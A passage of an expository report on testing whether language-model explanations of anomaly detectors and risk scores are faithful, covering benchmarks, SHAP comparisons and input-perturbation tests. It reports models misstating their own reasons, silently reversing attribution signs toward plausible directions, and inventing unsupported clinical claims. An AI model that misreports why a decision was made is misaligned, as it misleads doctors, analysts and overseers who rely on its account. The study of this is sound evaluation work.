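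The smaller Qwen found the true cause in 9 of the 26 incidents the detectors had got wrong, but it also disagreed with them in 89 of the 234 they had got right. If an operator had treated these disagreements as warnings, 9 of the 98 would have been correct.

Adding the detectors' known weakness to the evidence record would help more. One text by the larger Qwen stated that the vessel's temperature had changed at a plausible rate and that this indicated a genuine process change. With a single sensor, evidence of a slow change shows only that the *reading* changed. If the record included this limitation and noted that sensor drift would look the same, a faithful text could warn the operator about the detectors' most common error.

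### Time series with planted patterns

In Klymenko's study, a program can compare the stated cause with the planted one. Grading a longer explanation requires a more detailed reference answer, which researchers often have a language model write.

Lan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *AXIS*, built a benchmark from artificial series. A program generates each series, plants an anomaly in it, such as a spike, a shift in level or a break in a repeating pattern, and keeps the clean version for comparison. One language model writes a question about a short window of the series, which may or may not contain the anomaly. A second model writes the reference answer from a description of the anomaly and both versions of the window.

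AXIS is also the name of the system that answers the questions. Its language model reads the numbers in the window as text. A separate network processes the whole series and summarizes it as lists of numbers that take the place of words in the prompt. This gives the language model some context, since a sharp dip may be ordinary in a series that dips every hour. A language model acting as judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. On average, AXIS scored 4.19 to GPT-4o's 4.09 on multiple-choice questions, 3.65 to 2.64 on true-or-false questions and 3.02 to 2.68 on open questions. GPT-4o received a plot of the series with the window highlighted. People who ranked the answers to 140 of the questions also preferred AXIS.

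When Lan and colleagues removed the information about the whole series, the true-or-false score fell from 3.65 to 2.44. This suggests that much of the benefit came from better evidence, since the language model was unchanged.

The scores depend less on the planted anomalies than it may seem. In one published example, the program planted five consecutive spikes and the reference answer lists five elevated values, but the last is 0.71, and the same answer gives the normal level as about 0.7. Lan and colleagues also instructed the judge to ignore mismatched positions, so an answer could apparently put the anomaly in the wrong place without losing marks. AXIS was trained on answers of the same kind as the references, which probably helped it match their style.

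*Tiny but Trusted* (2026) starts from public data with annotated anomalies but obtains its reference explanations in a similar way. Several models that can read images write explanations from a plot and the anomaly's true location, and a scoring formula selects the best one. The formula rewards accurate intervals, clear writing and correct use of the plot, but it doesn't verify the anomaly's cause, which the location alone couldn't establish.

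An explanation can also be right about the cause but wrong about how it led to the alarm. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied AI agents that diagnose planted faults in an online service made up of many small programs. They annotated the path each fault took from one program to the next. Suppose a slow database delays payments, which delays the checkout page. An agent might correctly identify the database as the root cause and list the affected programs, but claim that the checkout page overloaded the payment program. An engineer who followed that account would investigate the wrong connection.

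Lu and colleagues found that the agents were worse at reconstructing these links than at listing the affected programs, even when they had identified the root cause. They also cite the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark, in which 76.0% of agents named a correct root cause but only 61.5% followed a verified path. A test that scores only the root cause would therefore overstate how good the explanations are.

### Checking image explanations claim by claim

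If images are annotated, a program can check several claims in each explanation without a written reference answer. *AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked 11,586 explanations of factory photographs this way. The explanations came from eleven models that accept both images and text, and each model had to state whether the product had a defect, what type it was and where it was.

AnomalyJev's small language model reads only the explanation. For each question it selects one answer from a fixed list, such as the name of a defect or "unspecified". A program then compares these answers with the annotations. It divides the photograph into a three-by-three grid and counts a location as correct if any square named in the explanation overlaps the marked defect.

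Wang and colleagues calculate two scores. The first, which they call "faithfulness", measures agreement with the annotated defect, which this report calls *correctness*. Their human raters also worked from a sheet labelled "correctness". The second score, completeness, measures how much of the annotated information appears correctly in the text, not how many of the factors behind the model's verdict the text mentions.

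If the verdict is wrong, both scores are zero. If it is right, the correctness score starts at 1, drops to 0.5 after one wrong detail and to 0.25 after two. Completeness is 0.5 for the right verdict, plus 0.25 for the right type and 0.25 for the right location. For a hypothetical hazelnut with a crack at the lower right, the scores would be:

| Explanation | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
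| There is a defect | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| There is a defect at the lower right | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| There is a crack at the upper left | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| There is a hole at the upper left | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| There is a crack at the lower right | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A text that states only that there is a defect scores higher on correctness than one that identifies the defect as a crack but gives the wrong location. This is reasonable for a measure of whether stated claims are true, but training or selecting models on this score alone would reward vagueness. Wang and colleagues found that any of the eleven models would rank first or second on correctness if it gave only its verdicts. The completeness score partly corrects for this, though a bare verdict still gets half marks.

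AnomalyGPT has the highest correctness score of the models, but its explanations often follow a template that contains few details the program can check. They also tend to include extra anomalies or give the wrong number of anomalies, and the program ignores these errors. On the smaller set of explanations that people also rated, the program ranked AnomalyGPT second and both human raters ranked it fifth.

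Five of the eleven models were built specifically to find anomalies, and they had no consistent advantage. They averaged 0.503 on correctness, compared with 0.439 for the six general-purpose models, and 0.543 on completeness, compared with 0.514. Neither difference was statistically significant. With so few models in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage, but the two groups also overlapped in the rankings. LLaVA-OneVision, a general-purpose model, scored highest on completeness, while the specialised AnomalyR1 came ninth.

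The program's correctness scores had a correlation of about 0.94 with the ratings of two experts who co-wrote the paper. The correlation is this high partly because half of the 440 rated explanations concerned products without defects, which are easy to score because only the verdict matters. For physical damage such as cracks and scratches, the correlation was 0.715. The method is probably reliable enough for comparing models over thousands of explanations, but less reliable for deciding whether a particular explanation is right.

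### Detectors that report their own reasons

In all these image explanations, the model that wrote the text also made the decision, and the annotations don't record how. A detector can instead report its own calculations as reasons, without a language model. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector for factory photographs. It combines three scores that respond mainly to *logical* defects, such as a missing part, with two that respond to *structural* defects, such as a scratch. The detector divides each score by a level that 99% of normal images stay below, so a value above 1 is unusual.

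The detector then reports which group of scores exceeded 1 by more. For a logical defect, it also reports the most unusual count and the normal count. For example, "label: 0 vs. 2" means it found no labels on a product that normally has two.

On average, the detector's choice between logical and structural matched the true type for 73.8% of anomalies. The figure ranged from 81.5% for breakfast boxes to 52.9% for boxes of pushpins, little better than guessing between two options. Li and colleagues conclude that the explanations are largely faithful to the detector's decisions, but the 73.8% measures how often the chosen type was correct. If the detector flagged a scratched bottle because it miscounted the labels, "logical" would be the faithful answer, but the test would count it as wrong.

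The case for faithfulness rests on how the detector works, since the reasons reuse the scores that produced the decision. Even so, they may not match the decision exactly. The detector calculates its overall score as

$$S = \left(\sum_b \hat{s}_b^{\,6}\right)^{1/6}$$

where $\hat{s}_b$ is the adjusted score from component $b$. The sixth power gives the highest scores much more weight. Suppose the three logical scores are all 1.3 and the two structural scores are 1.8 and 1.0. The logical scores exceed 1 by a total of 0.9, and the structural ones by 0.8. If the program adds up these excesses (Li and colleagues write only that it "aggregates" them), it would report a logical defect. But the structural scores contribute about 71% of the sum inside the brackets, so they did more to produce the alarm. The reported reason would be unfaithful even though it came from the detector's own numbers. Applying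 the same sixth powers to the reasons would remove the mismatch.

The detector's counts can also be wrong. Li and colleagues show two normal bags of screws with identical contents in which the detector counted different numbers of nuts. A report that stated a wrong count would be faithful, because the detector used that number, but it would be wrong about the bag.

Stanzione and colleagues also tested whether detectors' own calculations could be used to locate a fault. For three detectors that were good at noticing failures in the storage cluster, they ranked the 171 measurements by how much each contributed to the anomaly score. The rankings were almost no better than random at finding the measurements that belonged to the broken component. They may still have been faithful, since a detector may respond to a failed disk's effects elsewhere in the cluster, but they would be of little use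 to an engineer who has to replace the disk.

### From planted faults to real ones

Planted faults are usually cleaner than faults that arise on their own. Klymenko's benchmark gives some idea of how much this matters, because it includes a version in which the same types of event were added to recordings from a real water-circulation rig:

| | Simulated signals | Recorded signals |
|---|---|---|
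| Events detected | 96.3% | 80.8% |
| Detected events with the correct cause | 91.2% | 84.5% |
| False alarms per hour | 0.22 | 3.6 |

On the real recordings, the background sometimes changed faster than the detectors' settings allowed for, and the detectors misclassified some process changes as instrument faults. Some sensors reported values only in coarse steps, so the detectors couldn't use repeated values to identify a stuck sensor. The planted events were still artificial, and genuine faults could be even harder. The language models explained only incidents from the simulated version, so their explanations haven't been tested on the real recordings.

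Breaking a real system makes the data more realistic, but the label may then describe only part of what happened. In 16 of the 46 experiments in which Stanzione and colleagues killed storage software, the failure also triggered a bug that made the server stop reporting other measurements. Because the label gives the cause as a storage software failure, a test based on it could mark an explanation about the missing measurements wrong, even though that fault was real and perhaps more visible.

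Even a perfect label can't show whether a correct explanation is faithful. When Klymenko gave the smaller Qwen only the raw readings, it gave an instrument fault as the cause in 259 of 260 incidents, including 99 of the 100 actual instrument faults. In a test that contained only instrument faults, it would have scored 99%. But its answer hardly changed with the readings, so if it had cited a particular reading to explain one of those 99 answers, the explanation would probably have been unfaithful.

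## Comparing the text with the detector's feature attributions

Few banks or hospitals know the true cause of each anomaly in their data, but they can calculate SHAP values for every case their detector scores. A researcher can train a predictive model, calculate SHAP values for one case, have a language model explain the case, and check the explanation against those values. Most studies of this kind use predictions of credit risk, exam results or hospital deaths rather than anomalies, but the task is much the same because the text must explain why one case received its score.

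### From graders to extractors

*Explingo* (2024) describes an early system with two parts, a narrator and a grader. The narrator, built on GPT-4o, writes a text from a SHAP explanation, a note on how to read it, and a few example texts in the style an organisation wants. The grader, a judge model, scores that text. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites evidence that judge models agree with people about broad qualities of a text but are weaker at checking numbers. This weakness matters here because a SHAP table consists mostly of numbers.

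Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, gave the language model a smaller job and left the marking to ordinary code. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate SHAP values for one prediction and keep the four features with the largest values, ignoring signs.
2. Give the explainer those four features, each with its SHAP value, its value in this case, its average and a description. Ask for about ten sentences that make clear how important each feature was and in which direction it pushed, and that suggest why.
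3. Give the text to a second language model, the extractor, which doesn't see the SHAP values. For each feature in the text, the extractor records the implied rank, the direction and any value.
4. Compare these entries with the SHAP table.

Suppose an explainer writes this about the worked transaction, with invented feature values: "The customer paid 14 new people this week, and her account is only 12 days old. Money also leaves soon after it arrives, and the £400 transfer adds to the concern."

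| Feature | SHAP table | Text |
|---|---|---|
| New payees | 1st, raises the score, 14 | 1st, raises, 14 |
| Money passing straight through | 2nd, raises, 95% within a day | 3rd, raises, no figure |
| Young account | 3rd, raises, 12 days | 2nd, raises, 12 days |
| Transfer size | 4th, lowers, £400 | 4th, raises, £400 |

Rank accuracy is 50%, because swapping two features produces two errors. Sign accuracy is 75%, because the text gives the wrong sign for the size of the transfer, which lowered the score. Value accuracy is 100%, because the formula skips the feature for which the text gives no figure. A text that mentioned only the 14 new payees would score 100% on all three measures, so a tester also has to count how many of the important features each text names.

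### How often the texts disagree with the table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested four models on 60 predictions about football awards, credit risk and school exams. Members of the research team also wrote explanations of the same cases. The ranges cover four repeated runs:

| Writer | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90–98% | 98–99% | 96–99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88–91% | 98–99% | 98% |
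| Mistral Large | 84–87% | 98–100% | 98–99% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 82–83% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Researchers | 94–97% | 97–98% | 93–95% |

The models were about as accurate as the researchers, except on rank. They did worse with a short prompt that contained the same data but few instructions. Across the four models, sign accuracy was 77–92% with the short prompt and 96–99% with the long one, while rank accuracy was 64–80% with the short prompt and 82–93% with the long one. Vague wording may explain some of that gap, because the extractor can't recover a direction that the text doesn't make clear.

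The extractor seems fairly reliable. It found errors in all 60 texts that GPT-4o wrote from scrambled SHAP tables. It also flagged 8 of the 60 texts that the researchers wrote, and 7 of those 8 contained a mistake or an ambiguity. But a scrambled table usually produces several errors, so this doesn't show that the extractor would catch a single wrong sign.

High accuracy per feature can still leave many texts with an error, so the share of texts with an error is more useful to an analyst who reads whole explanations. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* began with 100 texts by DeepSeek-V3 from the worst of four runs, chosen to leave room for improvement. The texts had 90.0% of ranks, 95.8% of signs and 99.0% of values right, but 31 of them contained at least one error.

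Accuracy varies widely between models. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applied the same measures to five models and 400 unfavourable decisions, such as refusing a loan or a promotion. Sign accuracy ranged from 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. A bank that chose a small model to save money could therefore report the wrong direction of effect for more than a quarter of the main features.

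People, rather than an extractor, can make the comparison. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that predicts which psychiatric patients will return to an emergency department within 30 days. The explainer received each patient's data and SHAP values, along with statistics for all patients. Two students, one in medicine, judged that 99 of 100 texts represented the SHAP values correctly. But they used a looser standard, accepting a feature as the most important if it appeared at or near the top of the SHAP summary plot. Such plots normally cover all patients, so a text could pass with the wrong order for the patient it described.

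### When the attributions contradict common sense

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested how language models explain absurd-looking SHAP tables by reversing the order of the features' importance and flipping every sign. In one flipped table, scoring goals reduced a football team's chance of winning the man-of-the-match award. In the models' explanations, 15–31% of the signs matched the original tables, compared with about 4% at most if the models had followed the flipped tables as well as they followed the real ones. The models had changed many signs back to the plausible direction, most often for a student's past exam failures in the school data.

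Such a problem may not make the reasoning sound strange. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this by measuring the perplexity of the explainers' reasons, which is how unexpected a language model finds the text. For Llama and Mistral, the reasons became slightly less unexpected after the flip, so the models apparently wrote convincingly about a nonsensical table.

Real SHAP tables can be surprising too. In a well-known set of German loan applications from the 1970s, the detector used by Van den Bulck and colleagues counted having no checking account, no known savings and a credit history labelled "critical" in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80–94% of the time. Across all the data and models, 86% of sign errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues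 call these errors "plausible falsehoods".

Some of the falsehoods came from asking the models to explain a decision that the listed features did not support. In a third of the school cases, all three of the top features counted in the student's favour, but the predicted risk of failing was still above the 10% threshold. Two Mistral models presented these strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past. An anomaly detector with a low threshold could easily produce the same situation. A better prompt would let the explainer write that none of the listed features accounts for the flag.

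These errors were more common in texts about women. In data on Saudi employees, the detector always treated one to five years of work experience as a good sign, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature in 37% of texts about women and 70% of texts about men. Changing the employee's stated age group had almost no effect on accuracy, which suggests that the feature values caused the errors. A bank therefore couldn't fix this problem by hiding customers' age or sex from the explainer.

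Checking and rewriting the text can reduce errors. In *An Agentic Approach*, an extractor compares each text with the SHAP table and lists the features with errors, and the explainer then revises the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 3 after two revisions. But the same extractor determines when a text needs no further revision and counts the remaining errors, so any error it misses is neither corrected nor counted.

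The researchers also tried adding two roles, one that turns the detected errors into specific instructions for the explainer and one that suggests ways to make the text more coherent. With only the first, 9 texts still had errors after two revisions. With both, 28 did, and rank accuracy had fallen from 90.5% to 86.0%. With Mistral Medium 3.1 in all four roles, 47 texts had errors, more than at the start. Some coherence suggestions grouped related features, which changed their implied order. Others reversed a feature's direction to match common sense.

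### Explaining a score without its attributions

All the explainers above received the SHAP values. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested an explainer that did not. The detector predicted whether intensive care patients would die in hospital, using data from the first 24 hours. The explainer, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, received the patient's data and the predicted risk, and had to infer from these which measurements the detector had relied on.

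Zhu and colleagues compared using this model with a single prompt and with a pipeline of four prompts for interpreting the data, applying clinical guidelines, considering possible causes and writing the final text. Both methods explained the same 38 cases, but SHAP values were available for only 14 of the usable ones.

To compare each text with the detector's three most important features, they used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either:

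$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the text names three features and one of them is in the detector's top three, the two lists share one of five different features, so the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. If they shared two, the overlap would be 2/4, or 0.5.

| | Single prompt | Four-step pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top three SHAP features | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Agreement with the predicted risk level | 13 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
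| Use of clinical guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Clinical plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |

Both overlaps are very low. If a text named three features at random from a list of 20, the expected overlap would be about 0.09, so the pipeline may have done no better than chance. Half of the single-prompt texts shared no feature with the detector's top three.

The gain in guideline use is much clearer than the loss of overlap. The 95% intervals for guideline use are far apart (0.071–0.238 and 0.571–0.929), while those for overlap partly coincide (0.075–0.279 and 0.018–0.143). The gain is also unsurprising, since one of the four steps was to apply guidelines. That step may also have lowered the overlap by adding features to the text. A text that names all three top features and four more from a guideline has an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43, although it omits none of the top three.

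Zhu and colleagues also removed impossible values, such as very low blood pressures, from the explainer's input but not from the detector's. If such a value had raised a patient's predicted risk, nothing in the explainer's input would have shown it. After this cleaning, the explainer had no blood pressure reading for 84.7% of patients and no lactate reading for 81.5%, even though lactate was among the detector's most influential features.

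A larger model would probably write better texts, but it would still have to guess why the detector flagged a customer. Some evidence from finance suggests that language models are poor at such guesses. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared the SHAP values of LightGBM, a common type of decision-tree model, with those of language models that classified financial records. The two kinds of model agreed on the direction of a feature's effect only 50–60% of the time. A language model's own assessment of a customer is therefore weak evidence of why a different model flagged her.

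### Why NEURON scored so much higher

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, also explained predicted deaths in intensive care, for patients with acute heart failure. Their texts covered 94.2% of the attribution mass, which is the share of the SHAP values, ignoring signs, that belongs to features the text mentions. (In the worked transaction, naming three of the five factors covered 91%.) Set beside an overlap of 0.171, this looks like a huge improvement, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

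| | Zhu and colleagues | NEURON |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions in the prompt | None | Ranked, with directions |
| Who selects the features to name | The language model | Mostly ordinary code |
| Size of the language model | 3 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
| Texts scored | One for each of 14 patients | 30 about the same hospital stay |
| Measure | Overlap with the top three | Share of attribution mass |

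The explainer in NEURON received the ranked SHAP values together with the patient's measurements, clinical notes, medical thresholds and related medical terms. Python code wrote the passages that list the main drivers and the patient's values, and the language model received these passages as input. High coverage therefore mainly shows that the model kept what the code supplied. The design is sensible, but high coverage doesn't show that a language model can work out a detector's reasons.

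A text can also score high on coverage and low on overlap. If it listed all of a detector's features, it would cover 100% of the attribution mass, but with 18 features its overlap with the top three would be only 3/18, or 0.17, about the same as the single prompt's. Coverage also doesn't account for direction. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues required each feature's name, value and direction to be right together, the score fell from 0.942 to 0.718.

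NEURON's detector also uses 32 numbers that encode the patient's medical codes in a form that nobody can read. Chandrasekaran and colleagues excluded these from the calculation of the 0.942, along with features whose SHAP values were very small. The texts may therefore cover noticeably less than 94% of what moved the score. It would be more honest to tell doctors how much of the prediction came from inputs that the text can't explain.

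Chandrasekaran and colleagues also had a judge model rate NEURON's texts alongside plain written versions of the SHAP values. For faithfulness, NEURON's texts scored 0.761 and the plain versions 0.753. A direct copy of the attributions should score very well on faithfulness to them, so this result suggests that the judge's score measured something else. The plain versions varied slightly between runs, which may have lowered their score a little. The gap was much larger for how well the texts helped a reader make sense of the case, where NEURON scored 0.793 and the plain versions 0.270.

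Despite strict instructions, the language model added claims that its inputs did not support. A smaller model sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine or dopamine, two heart drugs, when the record showed that the patient was not. Checking the stated values against the record would reveal this error, but measuring coverage of attribution mass would not, because the text does mention the right feature.

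### Checking explanations of fraud scores

Fraud analysts often want to know why one payment scored higher than others that look similar. Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, built a system for this question and tested it on simulated card payments. For each payment, a program finds the ten most similar past payments whose risk scores differ from it by at least 0.2. It then subtracts their average SHAP value for each feature $k$ from the payment's own:

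$$\Delta\phi_k = \phi_k - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\phi_{jk}$$

In the worked transaction, the burst of new payees has the largest SHAP value, 2.4, and money passing straight through has 1.6. If the average SHAP values for the ten similar payments are 2.3 and 0.2, the differences are 0.1 and 1.4. New payees are then a shared reason for suspicion, and money passing straight through explains why this payment scored higher.

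The program gives every piece of evidence an identifier, and the language model must cite these identifiers in its explanation. Another program checks the format, the citations, the stated limitations, and the labels that compare the payment with the detector's usual behaviour. If the explanation fails, the model receives the errors and gets one more attempt.

Dou and Cao ran the workflow three times on each of 300 payments. They also gave the same language model the same files and question without the workflow. All 900 explanations produced with the workflow passed the checks. Without it, the model used SHAP values in 475 of 900 runs and compared the payment with others whose scores were different enough in only 16. It never cited evidence identifiers, but Dou and Cao had not asked it to. The comparison therefore mostly shows that a model follows a procedure more consistently when given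 one. That is useful for a bank, but it gives little evidence about which explanations were more faithful.

One payment had a score of 0.93. Without the workflow, the model compared it with other high-risk payments and gave the amount as the main reason for the score. With the workflow, the model compared it with similar payments that had an average score of 0.38. Their amounts had also raised their scores, so the explanation instead emphasised the customer's average spending over the past day and week. Both explanations could be faithful because they compare the payment with different groups, just as SHAP values can be calculated with different baselines.

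The method looks less suitable for payments with middling scores. Because the program accepts score differences in either direction, a payment with a score of 0.5 could have similar payments at both 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging their SHAP values could hide why the payment differs from each group. Comparing it separately with the lower-scoring and higher-scoring payments would avoid this.

### Fidelity to the model and domain knowledge

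Zhu and colleagues' results seem to show a trade-off, in which text that follows medical guidelines reflects less of what drove the prediction. They recommend combining guideline-based text with a check against attributions. But their experiment can't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because their explainer never had the attributions. It had no information about the detector that it could lose by following the guidelines.

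The evidence for a real conflict comes from explainers that were given the attributions and changed them. An explainer can easily match both the SHAP values and what doctors or bankers expect when the two agree, but when they disagree, a plausible text may have to misreport the detector. An accurate report is most valuable in these cases. If a credit model treats a "critical" credit history as a good sign, someone should find out whether the label is misleading, the data are unusual or the model is wrong. If the explainer reverses the sign without saying so, the person best placed to notice the problem won't see it.

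An explanation can reasonably favour domain knowledge over the detector's attributions. A doctor treating a patient may care more about a dangerous lactate reading than about how much it affected a risk score. But the language model is then giving a second opinion on the patient, which could be very useful as long as the doctor doesn't mistake it for an explanation of the detector's output.

A text can include both the factors that moved the score and general medical knowledge if it keeps them apart. For a hypothetical patient, it might read: "The predicted risk is high mainly because of age and low oxygen. Lactate is also above the guideline limit, but it had little effect on the prediction." A tester could check both sentences against the attributions, and the claim about the lactate limit against the guideline. NEURON's published example instead lists several risk factors that "collectively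 elevate" the patient's risk. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had told the model not to mention SHAP or the detector's internal workings, so a doctor can't tell which factors moved the score and which are general medical knowledge.

Even a perfect match with the SHAP table doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the detector. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that their measures capture faithfulness to the model only if the table is faithful. Dou and Cao checked that their SHAP values added up to the detector's output, and the largest error was about five millionths. This rules out some software mistakes, such as using values from an old version of the detector. But SHAP values add up by design, even in the earlier example where a feature the model never used received almost half the credit.

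A more demanding test is to change a feature and see whether its SHAP value predicted the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features inside a language model. SHAP's importance ranking had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects, and the directions it assigned had no significant correlation with them. Those features are very different from the columns of a bank's database, so SHAP may well do better on an ordinary fraud detector. A bank can find out by changing a customer's account age or number of new payees and rerunning the detector.

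## Changing the input when the language model makes the decision

When a language model makes the decision itself, changing the input is also the main way to test its explanation. If the model flags a payment and gives the burst of new payees as its reason, a tester can reduce the 14 new payees to one and check whether the model still flags the payment. Herrewijnen and colleagues dispute that such tests are suitable for self-explanations, but several research groups have used them.

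Few of these experiments involve anomaly detection. In most, a model classifies a person, recommends something or answers an exam question, and the outcomes are usually common. The tasks closest to anomaly detection are predicting which companies will go bankrupt or which finance workers will let their licences lapse, and rating how risky a chatbot prompt is. Bankruptcies make up 3.9% of their dataset, and lapsed licences 2.1% of theirs. Rating prompts resembles an analyst's triage, but every prompt in that experiment contained several risky passages, so the models never had to pick out a rare bad case from many ordinary ones.

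### Necessity and sufficiency

A factor is *necessary* to the extent that changing it changes the output. It is *sufficient* to the extent that keeping it, while masking everything else, preserves the output. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, a study from the bank BNY, measure both as proportions of repeated runs:

$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[M_t(x_{-f}) \neq y\right] \qquad PS(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[M_t(x_{+f}) = y\right]$$

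Here $y$ is the model's original output, $x_{-f}$ is the input with only factor $f$ changed, $x_{+f}$ is the input with only $f$ kept, and $M_t$ is the model's output in run $t$. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a language model flags the worked transaction and gives three reasons, in this order: new payees, money passing straight through, and night activity. A tester runs each altered payment ten times, with these invented results:

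| Factor | Place in the explanation | Flagged after changing it | Necessity | Flagged with only this factor | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of new payees | 1st | 4 of 10 | 0.6 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| Money passing straight through | 2nd | 7 of 10 | 0.3 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| Night activity | 3rd | 10 of 10 | 0.0 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| Young account | Not named | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |

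The explanation lists its three factors in the right order on both measures, so its rank correlation with each is a perfect 1. But it leaves out the young account, which scores higher than night activity on both. A tester therefore has to check which factors the model names as well as their order. The two measures also differ on whether the young account matters more than the money passing through.

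Sufficiency is not very informative for cases that the model doesn't flag. A payment with almost every detail masked will probably look harmless, so nearly any factor would count as "sufficient" for the model's decision not to flag a payment. A bank that uses this measure should calculate it on flagged cases.

### Choosing advisers and rating prompts

Pawar and colleagues gave language models two tasks. In one, the models chose one of 13 financial advisers for each of 100 invented clients, each described by 18 fields such as age, wealth and financial goals. In the other, the models rated 100 invented chatbot prompts from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data.

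For every decision, the models named the three factors that had influenced it most, using a fixed list of names that the researchers chose after comparing 13 prompt formats. The instructions also told the models to consider whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether that factor alone would determine it, which indicated roughly what the test would measure.

Pawar and colleagues count eight models, but four of these are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 therefore accounts for half of each average:

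| | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Responses where an unnamed factor had higher necessity than a named one | 58% | 26% |
| Responses where an unnamed factor had higher sufficiency than a named one | 58% | 9% |

Swapping two neighbours in a correct ranking of three factors gives a correlation of 0.5, while random rankings average zero. The stated order was therefore informative but often wrong. The correlation also varied widely between models. For prompt ratings, the correlation with necessity was 0.01 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.71 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

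The 58% omission rate is less serious than it sounds. Only one of the 816 possible sets of three client fields contains the top three, so a model choosing at random would omit a stronger field 99.9% of the time if no scores were tied. The test also compares the strongest of 15 unnamed fields with the weakest of three named ones, using three runs per field, so chance variation makes omissions look more common. In the prompt task, a model that names three of the risky passages leaves at most one unnamed, which partly explains why omission rates are lower there.

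The models were better at naming factors that mattered in general. Across all clients, how often they named a field correlated at 0.90 with its average necessity. For prompts, the correlation was only 0.69. The models most often named jailbreak attempts, which try to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the ratings. A reviewer who relied on the explanations to learn what drove the ratings would focus on the wrong kind of risk.

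GPT-5.4 selected factors better with more reasoning. In its adviser choices, it omitted a factor with higher sufficiency 76% of the time without reasoning, 60% at low effort, 48% at medium effort and 40% at high effort. For prompts, this rate fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the named factors improved less consistently. In the adviser task, the correlation between this order and necessity rose from 0.19 without reasoning to 0.45 at medium effort, then fell to 0.35 at high effort.

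One control experiment casts doubt on the smaller effects. Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, which ideally would leave the rating unchanged. The rating changed in about 31% of runs, whether the model had named that risk first, second or third. In the main experiment, deleting the risk named third changed the rating in only 22% of runs. Some of the measured influence of minor factors may therefore reflect sensitivity to wording, especially since even a one-point shift on the five-point scale counts as a change. The comparison is rough because the control covered only two of the models. The evidence is stronger for the factors named first, since replacing one with a different kind of risk changed the rating in 71% of runs.

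### Answering from the names of features

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* studied tasks closer to anomaly detection. It used four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a Hong Kong finance worker's licence would lapse within a month. It then calculated SHAP values for these estimates, which took about 440 model calls for each loan.

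The researchers recorded a feature's direction as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise as the feature's value rose, negative if they tended to fall, and neutral if there was little correlation. They separately asked each model to choose one of these three directions for each feature and briefly explain why. Gemma 2's answers matched its own SHAP directions for 57% of features on average, the highest of the four models. The figure was 47% for Llama 3.2, 37% for Mistral and 29% for Qwen 2.5, while random guessing would give 33%.

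Gemma's result is based on only 47 features. The model was right for 13 of 20 in the bankruptcy data and 8 of 12 in the loan data, but only 6 of 15 in the licence data, where the outcome was rarest. The 33% baseline is also uncertain, because if most of the SHAP directions were positive, a model that always answered "positive" would beat it without using any information about its own decisions.

The researchers suggest that the models base their answers on what the feature names mean. A model may associate "profit" or "liabilities" with a certain effect on bankruptcy, regardless of how the feature affects its own estimates. The researchers recommend replacing the names with neutral labels such as $f_1$ and $f_2$ to reduce this bias, but they did not test whether this works.

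Their experiment couldn't establish this cause, because each question gave the model only a feature's name and a description of the task, without a particular company or any feature values. The question was also ambiguous. It asked what impact the feature would have "on the classification task", and a model could take "positive" to mean that the feature was useful. The results are evidence that small models describe their general tendencies poorly, but they don't show how often such a model would misstate its reasons for flagging a particular company.

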